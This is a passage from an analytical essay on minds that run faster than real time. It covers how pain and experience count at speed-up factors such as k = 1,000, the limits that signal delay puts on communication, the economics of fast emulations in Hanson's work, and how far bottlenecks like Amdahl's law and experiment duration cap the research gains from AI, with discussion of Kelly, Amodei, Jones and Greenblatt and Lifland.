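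A flicker test measures how finely an animal's vision divides up time, but the rest of its mind may not be equally fast. The test could also give the wrong result for an emulation. At k = 1,000, an emulation of a person with a fast enough light sensor would see flicker up to about 60,000 Hz. With an ordinary camera taking 30 pictures a second, it couldn't reliably detect flicker above 15 Hz, and would seem slower than a human.

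Even a perfect test of speed would leave the moral question open. Researchers don't know how much faster one animal's mind runs than another's. They would know the speedup k of an emulation exactly, but would still disagree about whether a faster run contains more experience.

### One minute of pain at k = 1,000

Suppose an emulation at k = 1,000 feels a steady pain as intense as a person's headache. The table compares the emulation's pain with one minute of that headache, first when the pain lasts a minute of clock time and then when it lasts a subjective minute, which is 0.06 seconds of clock time.

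| What counts | Pain lasting one physical minute | Pain lasting one subjective minute |
|---|---|---|
| Physical duration | Equally bad | A thousandth as bad |
| Subjective duration | 1,000 times as bad | Equally bad |
| Number of experiences | 1,000 times as bad | Equally bad |

If subjective duration counts, a physical minute of this pain is like a headache lasting 16 hours and 40 minutes. A doctor who took one second longer to relieve it would add about 17 subjective minutes of pain.

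Counting experiences gives the same result if experience comes in frames. If a person's frames last 450 milliseconds each, the person has about 133 in a minute and the emulation has about 133,000. But this counts repeated frames separately. If only different experiences counted, an emulation whose experience never changed would have just one, however long the pain lasted. If a mind's experience were continuous, there might be no definite number of experiences.

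### Claims on resources

How experience is measured affects how much of the world's resources fast minds could claim. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that some digital minds could gain far more well-being from resources than any person can, and might therefore have stronger claims to them. Speed is one of several reasons they give. If subjective time counts, a happy emulation at k = 1,000 gains as much well-being in a calendar year as a thousand equally happy people. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have most of the well-being in the future.

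Mogensen points out that their argument from speed relies on the intuition he rejects. If he is right, being fast doesn't give a mind a greater claim, though it might have one for another reason, such as more intense pleasure.

Running a mind faster also does little by itself to make it use resources more efficiently. By Hanson's reasoning about cost, the computing power that runs one emulation at k = 1,000 could instead run a thousand at k = 1, with just as much subjective time between them. Apart from saving memory, speed mainly concentrates a large claim in one individual.

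If experience is measured in physical time instead, slower minds get more of it from the same computing power. The computing power that one emulation needs at k = 1 could run a thousand at k = 0.001, if there was enough memory to hold them all. In a calendar year, each would do less than nine hours of thinking, but together they would have a thousand years of experience by physical time. A society that measured well-being this way would have reason to run its happy emulations as slowly as possible and its unhappy ones as fast as possible.

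## Work and communication among minds of different speeds

The faster an emulation runs, the longer its colleagues' replies seem to take. Light takes 0.13 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and back, a delay that people on a telephone call hardly notice but a fast mind would.

### How far a conversation can reach

Suppose a mind will tolerate a delay of D subjective seconds. A signal then has D / k seconds of physical time to reach the other mind and come back, so:

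maximum distance = speed of light × D / (2 × k)

Hanson thinks emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. He gives a limit of 15 kilometres at k = 1,000, which matches a tolerance of 0.1 seconds. The table also gives distances for a two-second delay, which makes conversation awkward but possible.

| Speed-up factor k | Distance for a 0.1-second delay | Distance for a 2-second delay | Subjective wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth |
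|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 kilometres | 300,000 kilometres | 0.13 seconds |
| 100 | 150 kilometres | 3,000 kilometres | 13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 kilometres | 300 kilometres | 2.2 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1.5 kilometres | 30 kilometres | 22 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 15 metres | 300 metres | 1.5 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.5 centimetres | 30 centimetres | 4.2 years |

These distances assume signals at light speed. Optical fibre would shorten them by about 30 per cent.

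The two-second tolerance comes from Keith Henson, an engineer and space-settlement campaigner (not to be confused with Robin Hanson). In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he designs a deep-ocean community for minds running at k = 1,000,000. Each mind is a 10-centimetre cube, and the cubes form a single layer around a hollow sphere 300 metres wide, so that seawater can flow between them. The sphere has room for 28 million minds. Henson allows each one 20 kilowatts, which assumes hardware 1,000 times more efficient than a brain. Even so, the community would use about 560 gigawatts, roughly a sixth of the world's electricity, and more cooling water than flows down the Mississippi.

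Each tenfold increase in speed makes the sphere a tenth as wide, so its surface holds a hundredth as many minds. Reducing the tolerated delay to a tenth has the same effect. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, the sphere at k = 1,000,000 would be 15 metres wide and hold about 71,000 minds.

Henson suggests leaving a tenth of the cubes empty so that a mind can move next to someone it wants to talk to. The move would be hard at this speed, because sending 700 terabytes of synapse data in one subjective minute would require a link that carries data about 80 times faster than all the LineShine nodes in Feng and colleagues' simulation can read their own memory.

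### Cultures that drift apart

In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011), Cannell expects signal delay to make very fast minds drift apart, as human groups once did. For most of history, he argues, new ideas arose within a group much faster than they could reach distant groups, so cultures split and dialects became separate languages. Fast communication has reversed the trend, because a message now crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds. But at k = 1,000,000, a delay of 200 milliseconds becomes 2.3 subjective days, and at k = 1,000,000,000 it becomes more than six years. At the higher speed, Cannell thinks global governments and modern markets would be unlikely or impossible.

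Several of his supporting figures are wrong.

| Quantity | Cannell's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective speed of light at k = 1,000,000 | 300 metres per second | 300 metres per second |
| Subjective speed of light at k = 1,000,000,000 | 300 centimetres per second | 30 centimetres per second |
| Distance light travels in one cycle of a 100 GHz clock | 3 centimetres | 3 millimetres |
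| Time to send a mind of 10^14 bytes at 8 terabits per second, the transatlantic capacity in 2011 | About 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| The same transfer in subjective time at k = 1,000,000,000 | Hundreds of thousands of years | 3,200 years |

The errors don't affect his argument about delay, but they mean that a mind at the higher speed would have to be about ten times narrower than the desktop computer he imagined.

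Keith Henson makes a similar argument, but some of his delays are too long. At k = 1,000,000, he says a reply from the far side of the Earth would take three days instead of one and a half, and a reply from the Moon two months instead of one. He also says a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit would take 2,169 years, which he considers a long time for a single political community to wait, but the correct figure is 63 years.

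Cannell compares life at k = 1,000,000 to the Roman Empire and to America before the Civil War. The comparison exaggerates the isolation, since a Roman official in Egypt could wait weeks for an answer from Rome, while these minds would wait about two days. Waits of several weeks begin at around k = 10,000,000.

Hanson also doubts that delay has such a strong effect. Replying to Keith Henson in *Henson On Ems*, he points out that some cultures held together when messages took weeks, and that many separate cultures exist today although people can talk across the world almost instantly. This is a good reply for speedups of up to about ten million, but it is less convincing at a billion, where every exchange would take years.

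Fast minds seem more likely to drift apart from ordinary people than from one another, and moving the computers closer to the people wouldn't help. Cannell notes that the Indo-European languages grew apart over five or six thousand years. At k = 1,000,000, that much subjective time passes in about two days, and the fast community would age 900 years while a person slept for eight hours.

Readers of Cannell's post objected that a fast mind could slow down or pause to suit a distant partner. This works well if everyone slows down together, but a mind that slows down alone falls behind. While it spends an hour at k = 1, its neighbours at k = 1,000,000 live through 114 subjective years without it. Whether fast minds stay in touch therefore depends on which speeds they have reason to choose.

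### Which speeds would pay

Keith Henson expects emulations to run as fast as their hardware allows. He argues that quick thinking is attractive, so each would try to outpace its rivals. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson replies that emulations don't reproduce sexually, and that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, which most could not afford. A mind at that speed would also have a million times as much work to sell, which weakens the point about cost. But it would need all the hardware from the start, so only a rich emulation or an employer could pay for it.

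An hour of subjective time costs about the same at any k up to the top cheap speed. Running faster is therefore worthwhile mainly when someone benefits from having the work done sooner, or by one mind instead of several. In his economic analysis, Hanson looks for such cases, and for reasons to run more slowly.

An emulation that operates a machine needs to react about as fast as the machine moves, and any extra speed only makes its waits feel longer. One that deals with ordinary people all day would run close to human speed. Emulations that often talk to each other would choose similar speeds, and when their speeds differ, the slower one could borrow faster hardware for the meeting. A meeting that lasts one subjective hour takes 3.6 seconds at k = 1,000 and 0.45 seconds at k = 8,000. If the faster emulation slowed down to k = 1,000 instead, the meeting would take as long as eight subjective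 hours of work at its usual speed.

Faster minds have an advantage in competition. In a negotiation, an emulation running eight times faster than its opponent gets eight hours to prepare for each hour the opponent gets. A project also has to finish before the world changes too much for it to be useful. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks. Even if it doubled only once a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold during a project that took a year at k = 1. At k = 1,000, the same project would take less than nine hours.

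Small delays already matter in financial trading, where firms compete on speed. Keith Henson quotes a talk by Kevin Slavin, who described trading firms taking over buildings in Lower Manhattan to be near the point where internet cables enter the city. Firms on Wall Street were eight microseconds behind them. An emulation at k = 1,000 would experience this delay as eight milliseconds, which is long enough to lose a trade, though it wouldn't disturb a conversation.

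Rest is another reason to speed up. Hanson thinks emulations might work 12 hours in each subjective day and usually run faster during leisure than at work. If one worked at k = 1,000 and rested at k = 8,000, it would work for 43 seconds and rest for 5.4. It would then be away for 11 per cent of clock time, instead of the half it would miss if it rested at its working speed.

Hanson predicts that speeds will cluster, because people who work together need matching speeds, and that each cluster will be about eight times faster than the one below. According to *Variations*, another chapter of his book, the most common speed would be within a factor of four of k = 1,000, or between 250 and 4,000.

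Hanson expects the clusters to become social classes, with faster emulations at the top. Differences in speed would also complicate elections. Under a rule of one vote per emulation, the owner of a mind at k = 1,000 could gain 999 votes by replacing it with a thousand copies at k = 1, using about the same computing power. He thinks votes weighted by speed could work, though someone would have to monitor every emulation's speed closely.

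### One fast manager

A single fast worker can also replace a team. Hanson suggests that very fast individuals might spend their whole subjective lives writing a single large software system. An emulation that does two related tasks doesn't have to explain one to a colleague, but it has to switch between them, and its skills are probably less suited to each.

In a lecture, Hanson applied this idea to management. He described a company of 256 workers in teams of four, each with a team leader. If every manager supervises four people, the 64 team leaders report to 16 managers, the managers to four vice-presidents, and the vice-presidents to one chief executive. Hanson would replace the 21 people above the team leaders with a single boss running 21 times faster than everyone else.

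The computing power is the same either way, but a message from a worker reaches the top in two steps instead of four. The boss also has enough time for everyone. If the team leaders run at k = 1 and the boss divides time equally among them, each gets about 20 subjective minutes per clock hour, while a manager with four subordinates could give each of them 15. The team leaders could speed up for their meetings so that neither side had to wait.

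A drawback of this arrangement is that the boss ages 21 times faster than the workers. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries. If the limit were 200 years, the boss would have to retire after less than ten years of the workers' time. An earlier copy of the boss could take over, but it would not remember what the boss had learned since the copy was made.

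### Why not run everyone at the top speed?

One critic of the lecture asked why only the boss should be fast. A company of 16 workers, four team leaders and one chief executive, all running 16 times faster than Hanson's workers, would do the same work in the same time. It would need to store only 21 minds instead of 321, and every task that had to happen in sequence would take one sixteenth as long.

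Others in the discussion defended Hanson's version. One suggested that a company might need 256 different skills, for example to translate a book into 256 languages. Another said that coordinating people is hard, but the critic replied that his company is at least as easy to coordinate. A third noted that data centres already use many slower chips to save power. The critic then compared server chips at about 1.5 GHz with processors that enthusiasts had pushed to 8 GHz, a fivefold difference, and conceded that a 21-fold range of speeds might not be totally implausible. The comparison of clock rates is only partly relevant, since a company could also speed up an emulation by giving it more processors at the same clock rate.

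The memory saving matters less than the critic supposed. If Hanson's estimate, as AI Impacts reports it, is roughly right, memory is a minor expense at ordinary speed, and storing 300 extra minds would add almost nothing to the company's costs.

Hanson himself answered that faster emulations must be closer together to talk naturally, so they occupy more expensive space. He added that most tasks need to be done at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much earlier. The argument about space does not apply to a company whose workers run at human speed, because even a boss at k = 21 could talk comfortably with someone 700 kilometres away. It starts to apply at around k = 1,000, when that distance shrinks to the size of a city.

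Beyond that speed, the number of possible conversation partners falls steeply. In a flat city with evenly spread hardware, each emulation at k = 1,000 might have a billion others within talking distance. At k = 8,000, each emulation would need eight times as much hardware, so an eighth as many would fit into a square kilometre, and the area within talking distance would be 64 times smaller. Each could therefore talk comfortably to only a 512th as many others, or about two million. At k = 1,000,000, each could talk comfortably to only one other.

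The critic argued that a fast emulation in a cheap area would still have millions of people to talk to. He seems to be right at k = 8,000 but not at k = 1,000,000, unless the hardware is far more compact.

Losing so many partners could still lower productivity substantially. Among today's cities, one with twice the population tends to produce about 10 per cent more per person. If emulations followed the same pattern, dividing the number of partners by 512, or halving it nine times, would reduce the output of each subjective hour by 58 per cent. Speeding up from 1,000 to 8,000 would then be worthwhile only if finishing sooner more than doubled the value of the work. The real loss is probably smaller, because emulations could exchange written messages with distant colleagues or, as the critic suggested, slow down for occasional long-distance calls.

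Cooling adds to the price of central space. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of an emulation city. But a thousand slow minds give off as much heat as one mind a thousand times faster if each operation uses the same energy. Slower minds need less cooling for the same amount of computation only if hardware uses more energy per operation when it runs faster, as reversible circuits do.

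A common speed near k = 1,000 therefore seems a reasonable guess for work that depends on contact with many others across a city. Hanson expects this speed to fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. He expects faster emulations to be in city centres but the very fastest often to be on the outskirts, presumably because at their speed even the next building is too far away for a conversation.

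## How far faster thinking speeds up research

A mind that thinks a million times faster would finish a research project a million times sooner only if the project consisted entirely of thinking. Most projects also involve waiting for a culture to grow, a part to arrive or a colleague to answer, and faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits.

### The bottleneck formula

Let s be the share of a project's elapsed time that goes into thinking. At speed-up factor k, the thinking takes s / k of the original time and everything else still takes 1 − s, so:

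project speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. However large k becomes, the project speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − s).

| Share of time spent thinking (s) | Speed-up at k = 10 | Speed-up at k = 1,000 | Speed-up at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
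| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999999 | 10 | 999 | 500,000 |

Even in the last row, a mind at k = 1,000,000 speeds up the project by only half that factor, because the millionth of the project that isn't accelerated takes as long as all the accelerated thinking. In a project that would otherwise last a year, that millionth is 32 seconds.

The formula also applies to small improvements. *Superintelligence 6*, another post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, supposes that Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on internet searches. If Google made searching 10 per cent faster, its staff would save 0.05 per cent of their time.

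The next table applies the formula to four kinds of project. The lengths and waiting times are illustrative assumptions.

| Project | Original length | Time not spent thinking | Speed-up at k = 10 | Speed-up at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 1 year | 1 hour, fetching papers | 10 | 8,700 |
| Software project | 1 year | 5 weeks, compiling and testing | 5.4 | 10 |
| Chip design | 2 years | 1 year, simulating circuits and making test chips | 1.8 | 2 |
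| Drug trial | 6 years | 5 years 5 months, treating and following patients | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For the chip and the drug trial, a mind at k = 10 already gets nearly all of the possible benefit. The proof gains far more, but only if the project ends when the mathematician is satisfied. If the project also includes six months with human referees, it shrinks from 18 months to six, a threefold speed-up.

A fast mind could start other projects while it waited. At k = 1,000,000, the year of thinking in the chip design would take 32 seconds. To stay busy through the year of waiting, the mind would need about a million such projects, each with its own set of test chips. It would finish many more designs, but each would still take at least a year.

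### Kelly's objection and Amodei's list

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI learns to design artificial proteins within hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced machines.

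Kelly objects that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the literature and thinking about it. That takes experiments, which last days, months or years in living things because they can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly expects AI to speed up science considerably, but he doesn't expect much to change immediately after it arrives.

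Even the scenario he criticizes includes a two-day wait for the courier, which would last almost 5,500 subjective years at k = 1,000,000. It also assumes that the proteins work the first time. If they failed, the mind would have to wait for another delivery.

One part of the scenario now looks more plausible. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators won a Nobel Prize. But it learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so it is an example of getting more out of existing data rather than doing without it.

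In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a fuller list of the limits a very intelligent AI would face once intelligence was no longer scarce. The last column of the table covers what extra thinking time would add in each case.

| Limit | Amodei's example | What more thinking time could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another | Reduce the number of experiments |
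| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Help design a bigger accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little |
| Human rules and habits | The law requires clinical trials | Suggest better procedures, which people must then accept |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

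More thinking helps very little with some problems, such as forecasting a chaotic system. If small errors in a forecast grow tenfold every day, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only six days, and a mind that spent a million years studying the old measurements would extend it by less.

Even so, Amodei guesses that millions of copies of an AI, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person, could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. At k = 10, the formula allows a tenfold gain only if biologists do nothing but think. Much of his estimate must therefore come from the number and ability of the copies rather than their speed.

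He is also open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, even though both average at least 100 years of progress per year. His reason is that experiments and equipment have to go through a certain number of rounds, which take a fixed time however many projects run side by side. If the typical discovery needs three one-year rounds, the first year produces almost no discoveries, but the fourth can produce a great many.

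### Needing fewer experiments

Kelly's argument is strongest if the amount of experimenting is fixed. But s describes how people do research now, and a mind with time to spare could do it differently.

Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium, and a week-long test can show whether a mixture contains that compound. A researcher who tests the compounds one at a time needs about 500 weeks on average. A researcher who tests half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, needs ten weeks, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 candidates to one. Ten laboratories could test ten carefully planned mixtures at the same time and identify the compound from the pattern of results after one week.

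Better planning has made this project 500 times faster, although no test runs any faster. The project can't get any faster because at least one week of testing remains. That week would last about 19,000 subjective years at k = 1,000,000.

Sometimes researchers already have the data but haven't seen what they mean. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about the immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate.

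Part of his evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* offers another possible reason, noting that James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA, did some of their most impressive work after they became famous, when they had generous funding and freedom. The CRISPR example is more convincing because a slow experiment plainly did not cause the delay.

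Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients in a trial rises with the inverse square of the effect it has to detect:

patients per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

The effect size here is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. An effect size of 0.1 requires about 1,600 patients per group, while 0.5 requires 64, so a better drug would need a smaller trial. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, but even a small trial takes five years if it tests whether a drug keeps people alive that long, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the outcome.

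Simulation could in principle replace all experiments. A project might have ten rounds, each with a month of thinking and a month in the laboratory. The table shows what happens at k = 1,000,000 if the researcher replaces the laboratory work with simulations that take an hour each.

| How the project runs | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher, ten experiments | 20 months | 1 |
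| Fast mind, ten experiments | 10 months | 2 |
| Fast mind, five better-chosen experiments | 5 months | 4 |
| Fast mind, ten simulations | 10 hours | about 1,460 |
| Fast mind, ten simulations and one experiment to check them | A month and 10 hours | 20 |

The fourth row shows a large gain, but its size depends on the computer's speed. Outside computers don't speed up with the mind, so each one-hour simulation lasts 114 subjective years, and raising k further would save almost nothing. A mind at k = 1,000 would finish the same project in about 17 hours. To save much more time, the simulations would have to run faster too, which is possible only if the calculation divides well among many processors.

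Kelly anticipated this reply. He accepts that simulations of atoms and cells could run many times faster than the real thing, but says that someone has to test them against real atoms and cells, which run at their own pace. As the last row shows, a single month-long check cancels most of the gain. The gain would return if later projects could rely on the same simulation without checking it again. Engineers already work this way with aircraft and bridges, whose physics they understand well, but biologists don't yet trust any simulated cell to that extent.

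Automation could also raise s, and with it the potential gain from faster thinking, by shortening the rest of the work. Gwern points out in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that as tools become faster, the people who use them take up a growing share of the total time. Suppose a project took a month of thinking and a month of laboratory work. If robots cut the laboratory work to a day, thinking would rise from half of the total time to 97 per cent, and the most that a faster mind could speed up the project would rise from a factor of 2 to about 31.

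### What a laboratory gains from faster machines

The formula treats a project as a series of delays. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes a different approach. Jones is an economist, and he models a laboratory with a fixed budget that it can move between tasks. In his central case, progress is the harmonic mean of what the laboratory achieves at each task. For two equally important tasks with outputs a and b:

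progress = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If both outputs are 1, progress is 1. If a becomes infinite, progress rises only to 2, because the laboratory still has to complete the other task.

About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on people and one-third on equipment, buildings and materials. If the equipment, buildings and materials became infinitely productive, the bottleneck formula with s = 1/3 would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 squared, because the laboratory in his model moves that third of its budget to the people doing the remaining tasks, who then get 50% more done.

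AI can't replace microscopes or electricity. If it could perform only half of the non-human tasks, the gain would fall to a factor of 1.44, even with infinite intelligence. Still, economic growth of 1.8 per cent a year would become about 2.6 per cent, and over 150 years living standards would rise about 47-fold instead of 15-fold.

The results change dramatically when AI takes over the researchers' own tasks.

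| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible gain in Jones's model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25 per cent | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 9 |
| 90 per cent | 225 |

These figures assume that the AI is infinitely good at every task it does, and that it also does all the tasks machines do now. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well or quickly it does each one. If more than half of human research tasks could not be done on a computer, even millions of geniuses running at 100 times human speed would produce less than a tenfold gain. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is mental, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

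His model overestimates how much some research would speed up, because it assumes that a laboratory can always finish its slowest task sooner by spending more on it. More money can't shorten a five-year trial, so the simple formula gives a better estimate for work of that kind.

The evidence for the harmonic mean comes mostly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They compared research teams in hundreds of fields to see how a team's results depended on its members, and the harmonic mean was close to the best fit for the median field. Jones assumes that fast and slow tasks combine in the same way as stronger and weaker team members, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

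He also gives an example from his own work. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. If a lifetime of work means 50 years, the computer is 26 million times faster, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The example shows that speeding up one step, even enormously, can achieve little. It is weaker evidence about a mind that does all its thinking faster, because economists never spent lifetimes inverting matrices and so had little time to save.

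Tests of AI systems can help to estimate the share of tasks they could take over. In PaperBench, a 2025 test, AI models tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best model completed 21 per cent. If those tasks had taken a fifth of the researchers' time and the model had done them instantly, the work would have gone about 1.3 times faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date. PaperBench and the translation of Bun also both involve cheap AI labour on work that needs only a computer, and neither comes close to testing a million-fold speed-up.

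Faster research in some fields may also help the world less than it seems. Jones argues that the economy has bottlenecks of its own, since people need food, housing and medical care as well as software. If half of all fields advanced 100 times faster and the other half did not change, the harmonic mean of their speeds would be only 1.98 times as high. Curing one disease has a similarly limited effect on lifespan, because someone saved from cancer can still die of heart disease. Growth also comes from sources other than research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of productivity growth to investment in more capital, such as machines and buildings, and only about a tenth to private research.

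### One researcher or a million

In a calendar year, one researcher at k = 1,000,000 does a million years of thinking, as much as a million researchers at ordinary speed do together. Which would discover more depends on how the discoveries are related.

If each result takes a month of thought and depends on the one before, the million researchers can complete 12 steps in a year, while the single fast researcher can complete 12 million. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* describes such a chain in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, mostly involved putting the sheet on a surface and attaching a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking layers of two materials without letting them short-circuit, placing wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath. A million physicists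 could not have started with the later experiment, because they would not have known how to do it. The single fast physicist would have known what to try next much sooner, but would still have had to wait for each sample.

Large groups also duplicate work. Another commenter points out that Watson and Crick were racing people all over the world, and believes that someone else would have found the structure of DNA within a few months. Extra money can also achieve little. *Superintelligence 6* compares government spending on renewable energy research, which rose steeply around 1980, with measures of how well the technologies performed. Some of those measures improved in almost a straight line, with little visible effect from the extra spending. The comparison is informal, and research can take many years to show results, but the comparison does not support the idea that progress rises in proportion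 to effort.

Economists sometimes express these losses with an exponent:

useful output = N^a

In this model, the output of N researchers is proportional to N^a, where a is less than 1 if they get in each other's way. At a = 0.7, a million researchers achieve as much as about 16,000 whose work never overlaps. At a = 0.3, they achieve only as much as 63. A single fast researcher avoids this loss, which is a strong argument for speed.

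A group of researchers has the advantage of variety over a single sped-up researcher. Suppose that solving a problem requires an unusual idea, and that a randomly chosen researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of thinking of it in a year. Among a million different researchers, about ten will have the idea on average, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. A single researcher's chance over a million subjective years depends on why the idea is rare. If having it is a matter of luck, the chance is the same as the group's. If it depends on temperament or early training, the extra years may barely raise the chance above 1 in 100,000.

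A real mind would fall in between, since people change their views over time. A modest amount of variety might recover most of the advantage. A thousand different researchers at k = 1,000 would do the same amount of thinking in a year, reach 12,000 steps along the chain and could check each other's work.

### A year of research in a day

A lone researcher will find criticism harder to replace than knowledge. Gwern explores this using the Hyperbolic Time Chamber, a room in the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. A year passes inside for every day outside, so anyone who enters gets a 365-fold speed-up. Nothing can enter or leave until the year is over.

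Gwern concludes the chamber would be surprisingly useless for research. Scientists would have to bring every book, chemical and spare part they might need, and one missing item could hold up a project for the rest of the year. They would also have no one to tell them that their approach was wrong or that another field had already solved the problem. People are worse at finding faults in their own work than in other people's, so an isolated researcher could easily waste a month, and therefore a year. A group would help, but it might settle on the same mistake. Gwern thinks academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would almost certainly waste their time.

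The researchers would also age. Someone who used the chamber to earn a dozen doctorates in a few weeks would come out middle-aged. Gwern expects the main customers to be those in a race, such as hedge funds, and those who want to age something quickly, such as cheese or wine.

The chamber's one advantage over a fast emulation is that it speeds up everything inside it. A scientist who could keep monkeys alive in there could complete a 20-year study of ageing in 20 days. Kelly's objection would not apply, because the monkeys' cells would live through the full 20 years. An emulation, unlike a scientist in the chamber, can communicate with the outside world, but it would have to wait 20 years for the monkeys to age.

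Gwern thinks an emulation escapes most of the chamber's drawbacks. It can use the internet, and if it has to wait, it can switch to another task or slow down. It doesn't need a year's supply of food and equipment. Its hardware can also run many other minds, and it doesn't grow old, so it would give up much less to earn the dozen doctorates.

These replies work well at a speed-up of 365, where a web page that loads in a second takes six subjective minutes, but less well at k = 1,000,000, where the page takes 11.6 days. If a critic takes a day to answer, an emulation at k = 365 waits a subjective year, as long as the chamber stays shut, and one at k = 1,000,000 waits 2,700 years. Pausing would not bring the answer any sooner, so an emulation at the higher speed would be either isolated or slow unless other minds ran about as fast.

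### Vinge's dog

All of these comparisons assume a mind that can make discoveries. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. A dog would probably fail even with a billion subjective years, which would take a thousand calendar years at k = 1,000,000, because it lacks the language and abstract concepts that would let it build on its own earlier thoughts. The world's many hundreds of millions of dogs already do roughly that much thinking every year or two without producing such an insight, but they do it in parallel, die young and write nothing down, so this doesn't settle what one immortal dog could do.

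The usual reply is that humans, unlike dogs, can already do science. Given enough time, people with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors worked out calculus, genetics and quantum mechanics. A fast human mind would have the same ability and would only need to use it faster.

History supports this reply better for an accelerated community than for an accelerated individual. Calculus and genetics came from people who read one another's work, argued about it and, in the case of genetics, spent years growing peas and breeding flies. Members of an accelerated community could still read and argue with one another at their faster pace, but experiments like those in genetics would take as long as before because the plants and animals would grow at their usual rate.

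Vinge could still be right that a better mind would achieve more than a faster one. However, the economics newsletter Noahpinion quotes a conjecture that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper limit, and that gains become small as a mind approaches it. On this view, able people are already fairly close to the limit, machines would outdo them mainly through speed and memory, and there may be no mind as far above humans as humans are above dogs. This is only a conjecture, though, and the gap between dogs and people shows that minds can differ greatly.

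### The slow corporation

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so it doesn't have to wait for experiments on living things. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies to estimate how much faster it could go. Each company gets the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by one H100 chip. The last row of the table divides that total by the years of human or AI work.

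| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | A normal mixture | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |
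| Computing per researcher-year | 650,000 chip-years | 2,500 chip-years | 1 chip-year |

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company, AutomatedCorp, whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people and so do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, which leaves about 17 for speed and better coordination.

SlowCorp's staff have plenty of chips but only a week to think of experiments, write the programs and interpret the results. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. If having so much less time and labour slows research that much, he argues, having so much more should speed it up by about as much. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

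If speed were AutomatedCorp's only advantage, a 20-fold gain at k = 50 would require s to be 0.97. But it also has 50 times as many researchers, and they are better, so the 20-fold estimate already reflects a severe shortage of another input, which in this example must be computing.

Losing some of an input can matter more than gaining the same amount. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a farm, where taking away most of the water ruins the wheat but adding much more does little good. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing available to it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. These aliens might suspect that thinking at human speed would barely help them, and they would be wrong, so people should not be confident that faster thinking would barely help them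 either.

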